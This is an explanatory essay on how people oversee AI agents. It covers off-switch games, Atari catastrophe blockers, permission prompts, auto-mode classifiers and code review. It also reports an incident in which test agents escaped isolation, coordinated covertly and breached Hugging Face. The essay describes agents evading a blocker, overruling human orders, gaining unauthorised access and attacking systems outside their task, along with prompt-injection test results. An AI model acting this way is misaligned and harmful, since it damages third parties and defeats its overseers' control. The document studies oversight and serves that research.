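The veto makes the unsure robot more useful, because without it the robot would do nothing. For the confident robot, the veto only removes a 5% chance of losing 20, which is worth 1 on average. If the delay and the demand on the human's attention reduce the value by more than 1, the confident robot should act at once. This is the same comparison as in the general cost model, applied to a check that never makes a mistake.

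A larger possible loss justifies a more demanding check only up to a point. If the confident robot stood to lose 2,000 instead of 20, its gain from waiting would rise only to 9.5. Acting unchecked would then be worse than doing nothing, so the robot would do nothing without the human, and the human could add at most the value of the good action.

That reassuring result depends on the robot having the right probabilities. Suppose the robot believes it is in the confident case but is really in the unsure one, and asking lowers the payoff by 2. It acts without asking and loses 2 on average, when asking would have gained 4. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply by Carey, makes this objection in general terms. The off-switch game is one of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, in which a robot has to learn what a human wants. Carey argues that the first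 version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and should still accept correction if it does. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests relying on one small, verified module instead of on the robot's entire set of beliefs about human preferences.

The objection matters for any strategy that is meant to work when the AI's purpose is wrong. The robot in the game has a good purpose, serving the human, and is unsure only about the details. If a bug made it falsely certain, it would have no reason to wait. A veto that the robot can't bypass doesn't have this weakness, but it also makes the robot ask when asking isn't worth it.

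### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. The car shouldn't offer an off switch, because a child that young would struggle to tell what was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the unsure robot gains 6 − 14*e* from waiting and the confident robot gains 1 − 10.5*e*.

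| Human's error rate | Gain for the unsure robot | Gain for the confident robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The unsure robot should ask anyone who is right more than about 57% of the time. The confident robot should stop asking someone who is wrong 10% of the time, even if that person can answer immediately and without effort. Nearly all of its proposals are good, so most of what it loses by asking comes from good actions that the human wrongly forbids.

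Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she forbids the +10 action about 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only about 2% of the time. This seems reasonable for harm that people can foresee, but it is too optimistic for hidden harm, like the Python upgrade that later breaks other programs, where a very large loss may look the same as a small one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead allows any pattern of human error, and the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

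A designer might try to get the robot to ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that take orders from a human. The first carries out every order. The second treats orders as evidence of what the human wants, then does whatever seems best for her. If the human sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot's model of her is correct, the second robot can always do better than the first, but only by sometimes disobeying. Its eventual advantage is larger when the human is less reliable, although it also takes longer to learn from her orders.

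The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In an invented example, a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 miles an hour, and its model of the driver includes only whether she likes or dislikes speed. The model can explain an order to drive at 30 or 70 but not at 50. If she wants 50 because it saves fuel, the car will treat her order as a mistake and overrule her. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot.

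The missing feature plays the same role as food in the King Midas problem. This suggests that a robot is most likely to overrule a veto when the veto is most needed. Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could have explained each one. If the model often fails to explain them, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

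### The price of asking and the limits of what the human knows

The original game has one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, drops both assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that is told "switch off" after proposing a bad action in the first round has a reason to stay on, because it might find a good action in the remaining 99. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still says "switch off", the robot has no reason to disobey.

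Human error is harder to deal with. People judge long plans badly, so the robot should ask about small steps, but longer tasks then require more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would probably never do anything unwanted, but Freedman and Gleave call it "practically useless". A robot that takes into account the burden of its questions will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave consider this acceptable if it asks when it is truly uncertain and still stops when told to.

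In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the robot and the human learn when asking is worthwhile. At each step, the robot either acts or asks, and the human decides whether to intervene if it asks. She can't override an action the robot doesn't ask about. In a small simulated world, the robot had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it in three places. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human didn't know the way and could only choose a random move that avoided the lava. As the two learned, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. The share of steps on which the robot asked and the share on which the human oversaw each fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

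That is a large improvement for a human with so little skill. But the pair learned where to be careful partly by entering the lava, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when the effects are irreversible. The human's part was also played by a program. In a second test, on office and household tasks, language models played both parts. Overman and Bayati leave trials with real people to future work.

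The robot may also know things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern one. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy program | Modern program |
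|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human does best to allow the program only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The human and robot average 1.75 if the robot runs the legacy program without asking and waits only with the modern one. So even a robot that shares the human's goals, and works for a human who reasons perfectly, should sometimes act without asking her. In this example, it does so only where the worst result is mild, and still asks before an action that could crash the computer.

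If the robot could tell her which program it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that partial improvements, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the best robot defer less often.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses a warehouse robot to show that a question can itself convey information. The robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100.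 The robot expects no correction, so it makes the dangerous grab without asking.

If both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a fault, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grab. The robot isn't sure she would mind the damage, but asking is worthwhile if the chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example the chance is 50%, and asking only after seeing a fault gains an average of 96 per proposal. A robot that asked about everything would lose this benefit, because she would learn nothing from its questions. Tong therefore suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative.

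In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer to humans when several of them interact. If two companies' agents compete for the same contract, the one that waits for approval may lose it to the one that doesn't, which gives agents another reason not to ask.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a veto with real people in *Trial without Error*. Their agents learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned rewards. Such an agent normally learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or something similar. The researchers wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, which they defined as anything the human overseer considered unacceptable even at the start of training.

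The researchers slowed each game down so that a person could watch every frame. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. After up to four and a half hours of this, they trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low so that it would let through as few catastrophes as possible, even if it blocked some harmless actions. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

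| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the human and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking them reduced performance only slightly. Agents with blocking still learned to play well, and they scored better than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them.

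Agents that received only the penalty never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after mastering the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 games. The attempts ended only when the researchers stopped it from learning and removed the randomness from its choices. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently. The same Pong Blocker worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes, so humans didn't have to repeat their work for each new agent.

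These catastrophes were easy to prevent because the overseer could avert each one at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier and an overseer would have to understand the game well to see it.

### Why Road Runner failed

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. By dying at exactly the right moment on level 1, the agent can repeat part of that level, where it scores more than it would on the harder level 2. The agent therefore had an incentive to die, but the Blocker was meant to prevent its deaths.

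The first version of the Blocker worked well early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the coyote. This way of dying was unlike the deaths in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker didn't block it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The agent tried many things at random and repeated what earned points, so it was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, though it hadn't set out to deceive anyone. A classifier that catches nearly all of an agent's early mistakes may therefore fail later if the agent keeps learning and harmful actions earn points. Choosing a plan because its preview looks good has the same problem.

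The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames of training data. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected data reduced deaths by a factor of 20. That still left 1 death in every 10,000 frames, which would be far too many if the deaths were real.

### How much labour a veto needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, *C*, with a simple formula:

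C = t × ρ × N

Here *t* is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

The formula implies that a safer agent takes more labour to oversee. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, a human would have had to watch continuously for 110 days to collect 120 examples for what the researchers call "such a simple concept".

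They also made an estimate for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take about two and a half years without a break. The researchers concluded that their method would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

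The same arithmetic is discouraging for office work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, that each review takes 30 seconds, and that a classifier needs 120 harmful examples. Collecting them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Harm also varies more in an office than in an Atari game where it means a paddle near the bottom of the screen, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

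Reducing any of these terms saves labour. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces *N*. Looking for catastrophes, preferably in a simulation, reduces ρ. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to stay on the left, where it rarely threatened the other barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to threaten them would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. An overseer could also rest while the agent was in familiar, safe territory, but the program that called her back would have to detect every new kind of danger.

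### What has replaced the 2017 method

Later researchers have mostly used human interventions to teach a robot as well as stop it. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds demonstrations, so the agent doesn't have to begin with random actions. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combines human intervention with a model that predicts the results of actions, one of the extensions Saunders and colleagues proposed.

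*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several further changes in robotics. ThriftyDAgger uses estimates of novelty and risk to determine when the human should take over, so she doesn't have to watch all the time. RLIF penalizes whatever the robot was doing when she stepped in, so her correction doesn't have to be nearly perfect. HIL-SERL stores her corrections and trains the robot on them repeatedly. In all of these systems, the human generally still has to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction.

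*UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control. The human remains only as a backstop. This resembles the 2017 change from a human overseer to the Blocker, except that the Blocker stayed fixed while the Road Runner agent kept learning. An intervention agent that keeps learning might adapt when the robot finds new ways around it, but it could also learn to miss something, which the human would then have to notice.

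For agents that use computers, predictive guardrails such as DreamGuard now do much of what the Blocker did, and commercial products ask users for approval before some actions.

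## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents have made vetoing an AI's actions an everyday task. These agents write and test software, often on the programmer's own computer, where a wrong command can delete files or publish private code. Before many of its actions, an agent shows a permission prompt, a short notice of what it is about to do, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Unlike the overseer in the Atari experiments, who had nothing else to do, the programmer is usually trying to get work done.

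### Which actions need approval

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is read-only by default. It can read files freely but asks permission before changing anything or running most commands. A few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, run without a prompt. Users can loosen these restrictions in several ways.

| Setting | What runs without asking | What still protects the user |
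|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Reading files and a few harmless commands | The user's judgement of each prompt |
| Saved rules | Any command that matches a rule the user has saved | Prompts for everything else |
| Sandbox | Commands that stay within chosen folders and approved servers | The operating system enforces the limits |
| Auto mode | Routine actions, and others that a second AI model accepts | The second model blocks the rest |
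| Bypass mode | Everything | Nothing in the permission system |

Manual approval remained the default in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's Codex has comparable settings, including Auto-review and Full Access modes.

Many users had stopped relying on prompts well before the change. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had saved a rule allowing some commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the prompts, so manual approval caught nothing in those sessions.

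### Approval fatigue

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, and reading a command properly takes 10 seconds. A careful user would spend about 17 minutes a day reading and would see a harmful command once every ten days on average. On the other days, approving every command without reading it would have the same result and save the 17 minutes. The user notices the saved time at once, but the harm from careless approval is rare and may come long after the click. Anthropic calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

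A permission prompt that appears before nearly every command gives the user almost no information about any particular command, unlike the question from the warehouse robot discussed earlier, which was a useful warning because the robot asked so rarely.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the commands in the example above. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more suggestive of reflexive approval because it shows that they do sometimes say no. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which has little to do with danger.

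A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

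Approval fatigue would explain that decline, but not why about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Programmers working on their own projects have more to lose and might approve it less often. If habit is the main reason, showing fewer prompts won't immediately restore people's attention.

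If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, prompts would have stopped roughly 10% of dangerous commands overall. Saved rules would lower that figure further. The company that ran the experiment was replacing prompts with its own alternative, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

### Confining the agent

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so the user doesn't have to judge each command. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. Claude Code prompts the user when a command needs access beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

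If the remaining 16% of prompts include all the harmful commands, each prompt is about six times as likely as before to concern a harmful command. The sandbox also restricts commands the user would have misunderstood, because the operating system enforces the limits whatever anyone approves. In the cost model, the sandbox mostly reduces the loss *L* from a harmful action rather than changing the catch rate.

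Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that one with permission to change a project can still damage it. Sandboxing also makes agents less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and many tasks need access to the network or the rest of the computer.

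InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless argues for fixed limits on files, networks and running programs, instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's good behaviour. These limits still apply when users are too tired to review prompts carefully.

### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether an action is acceptable. Anthropic built it in four steps:

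1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, lets the user review those edits later.
2. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning about it at length.
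4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In one incident that shaped the design, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. The classifier should block such a deletion because the request was vague and the effect is hard to reverse.

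Anthropic tested the two stages on real actions by its employees' agents and on simulated attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the agent much more useful but somewhat less safe. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, then over 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks but lets through about 10 more harmful actions. This trade is worthwhile unless missing a harmful action is more than about 800 times as bad as a false block. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once, so the trade seems sensible for ordinary coding but much less so for a company's live database.

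The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to clean up some work, for example, doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. These errors came from misreading what the user wanted, which avoidance strategies try to avoid having to infer, so better forecasting would not have prevented them.

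Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its block rate stayed the same as sessions went on. The testers caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have brought back every prompt. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed, so both seem to have tended to miss the same commands.

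This result applies to typical users. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's will look lower if its sessions are falsely flagged more often, even if the mode prevents no harm. Users also choose their own mode, and may base that choice partly on how risky the work is.

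The payroll company Gusto found that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But at a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure therefore doesn't show whether the classifier stops many dangerous actions there or hardly any.

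Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Codex and Claude models on 72 prompt injection scenarios, repeating each ten times. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, so the added review appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the test shows very little about what Anthropic's classifier adds.

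The comparison between the companies is also limited. It used a browser connection from Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. New users stopped Claude Code partway through 5% of its turns, while experienced users stopped it in about 9%.

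Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but safety doesn't seem to have been a common reason for interrupting. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and the next was that Claude Code was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also come from who keeps using Claude Code, since people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have trusted it more from the start.

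An interruption protects the user only if it comes before the effect is complete. It works well when an agent is spending an hour on the wrong approach, but comes too late when a command erases a database in a second, as happened to a user of the coding platform Replit in 2025.

Agents can also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions depend on the agent noticing a problem. They help when the agent recognizes its uncertainty, but fail in the case Carey described, in which a faulty system is confident.

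Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because such a rule would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the product that the rule would slow down, but the experiment with testers supports its point. People could fully comply with the rule while approving nearly everything they see.

### Review as the bottleneck

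Without permission prompts, someone still has to check the agent's work, but often at the end. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run Claude Code in auto mode so that engineers receive finished pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most enthusiastic users may also be the most likely to turn it on.

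In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, but the researchers cautiously estimate that AI itself increased it by a factor of 1.46.

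| | Before | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the totals refer to the same periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review seems to have been roughly fixed, and the extra work was approved without comment or left to machines. This resembles approval fatigue, except that each item is now a whole piece of work instead of a single command.

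AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance, even after adjusting for size. Such a delay directly reduces usefulness, but it was small compared with the increase in output. The company mostly avoided a larger delay by having work bypass human reviewers.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These measures can miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and developers don't reverse a change because of a problem nobody has noticed. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains.

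Open-source projects show a related pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review, and that those from contributors with little responsibility for the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, while He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. The results differ on how much extra work it takes to review AI-written code, but agree that much of it gets little human attention.

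### Competitive pressure to remove delays

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will tend to switch from AI systems that only advise to systems that act. One reason is Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.

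The law has an awkward consequence for permission prompts. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to review each action.

| Agent's time per action | Actions per hour with review | Speed-up from removing review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 40 | 1.5 times |
| 10 seconds | 90 | 4 times |
| 2 seconds | 112 | 16 times |

The reviewer is equally slow in each row, but the benefit of removing the reviewer grows as the agent improves. A firm whose competitors have already removed theirs may feel forced to follow. Branwen adds that people who only watch a machine lose the skill to correct it. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans eventually contributed more mistakes than good moves.

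Many Claude Code users turned the prompts off when nobody required them to, which fits this argument. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to persist. His example of Knight Capital, as a firm that could not have many humans in its trading process, is less convincing, because an automatic limit could have protected Knight without anyone approving each order.

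Asking for approval only of risky actions would avoid most of the delay that permission prompts cause. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. An agent that takes 2 seconds per action and waits 30 seconds for each approval would lose about 11% of its speed if it asked only about those actions, compared with 94% if it asked about every action. However, the 0.8% figure relies on an AI model's assessment of each action in isolation, and an agent can easily mistake the only copy of a file for a spare one.

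Auto mode shows that competition can remove a delay while leaving the check in place. Users who had rejected slow supervision accepted a faster kind, which caught far more in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on cost and delay. A sandbox also adds little delay, since it takes time to set up but doesn't make the agent wait at each step. Trading programs also act without approval, within price bands and limits on order size.

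None of this helps when a check really is expensive and the people who skip it don't bear the harm. With the first cost model's figures, a check was worth having once a harmful task caused a loss of more than about 1,500. Someone who would bear only a fifth of the loss, because the rest falls on customers or strangers, has no reason to use the check until the total loss exceeds about 7,500. Making that person liable for the whole loss would lower their threshold to about 1,500.

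Liability is limited because a firm can't pay for damage greater than its assets, and no payment would make up for the largest irreversible losses. Liability could also encourage companies to keep prompts that nobody reads, if a click on "approve" moves the blame from the company that built the agent to the user. A liability rule that accounted for approval fatigue would give such a click little weight.

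## When supervisors are slower than agents: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

People who no longer approve each action an agent takes rely on being able to interrupt it, which works only if they notice a problem in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible.

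Most of the details come from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not how OpenAI responded, so the response times below come only from OpenAI.

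### From the first signs to the discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a given flaw in software. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Some tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, which was only a proxy for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

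OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both around then. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a running ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

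Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They first obtained confidential data from the company's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday. After one agent posted a method that worked, hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their task.

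Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems started a separate investigation, which found stolen Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

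Hugging Face could repair much of the damage by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, and it found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But it could not undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

### Detecting, understanding, deciding and stopping

To intervene, someone has to detect that something is wrong, understand enough of it to respond, decide to act, and then stop the system. OpenAI had three chances to complete these four steps.

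| Step | Late June | 4 to 7 July | 11 to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | An alert on 27 June | An outage, then an alert on 5 July | An alert on 19 July, eight days after the first breach |
| Understanding | Staff traced the activity to the test | Staff found the break-in, but leaders missed the importance of the messages | Staff linked the alert to the test that day, and to Hugging Face on 20 July |
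| Deciding | Let the test continue | Repair the server and resume testing | Stop the test |
| Stopping | Did not happen | Server offline on 5 July, tests running again on 7 July | Began on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert |

The June and July failures happened at different steps. In June, staff had enough evidence to stop the test two weeks before the attack, but chose not to. In July, they acted within hours of an alert, but the alert came far too late to help Hugging Face. Faster detection would have helped a lot in July, but in June it would probably just have led to the same decision sooner.

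Even in the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

A full explanation took much longer than any of this. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and OpenAI's account is similar. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not built that check. The reports still differed about the motive six weeks after the attack, but nobody needed to know it to see that an isolated test shouldn't be connected to the internet.

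### How the intervention window shrinks

Supervisors had 46 days to intervene if counted from when an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in May, 14 days if counted from the June alert, and about three days if counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrative control over several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours.

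noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed 7,677 actions the agents took on 11 July, or more than five a minute. At that rate, agents could take almost 1,800 actions in the time OpenAI needed to respond on 19 July. A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 64 hours to review all those from 11 July.

This invented example separates the effect of agents' speed from the effect of their number. Suppose a harmful project takes 1,000 actions, the first of which gives a visible sign. A person can perform 20 actions an hour and an agent 200. The last column assumes that a tenth of the actions must be done in sequence because each depends on the one before.

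| Who is acting | Time if they can share all the work | Time if a tenth must happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| One agent | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 agents | 30 minutes | 57 minutes |
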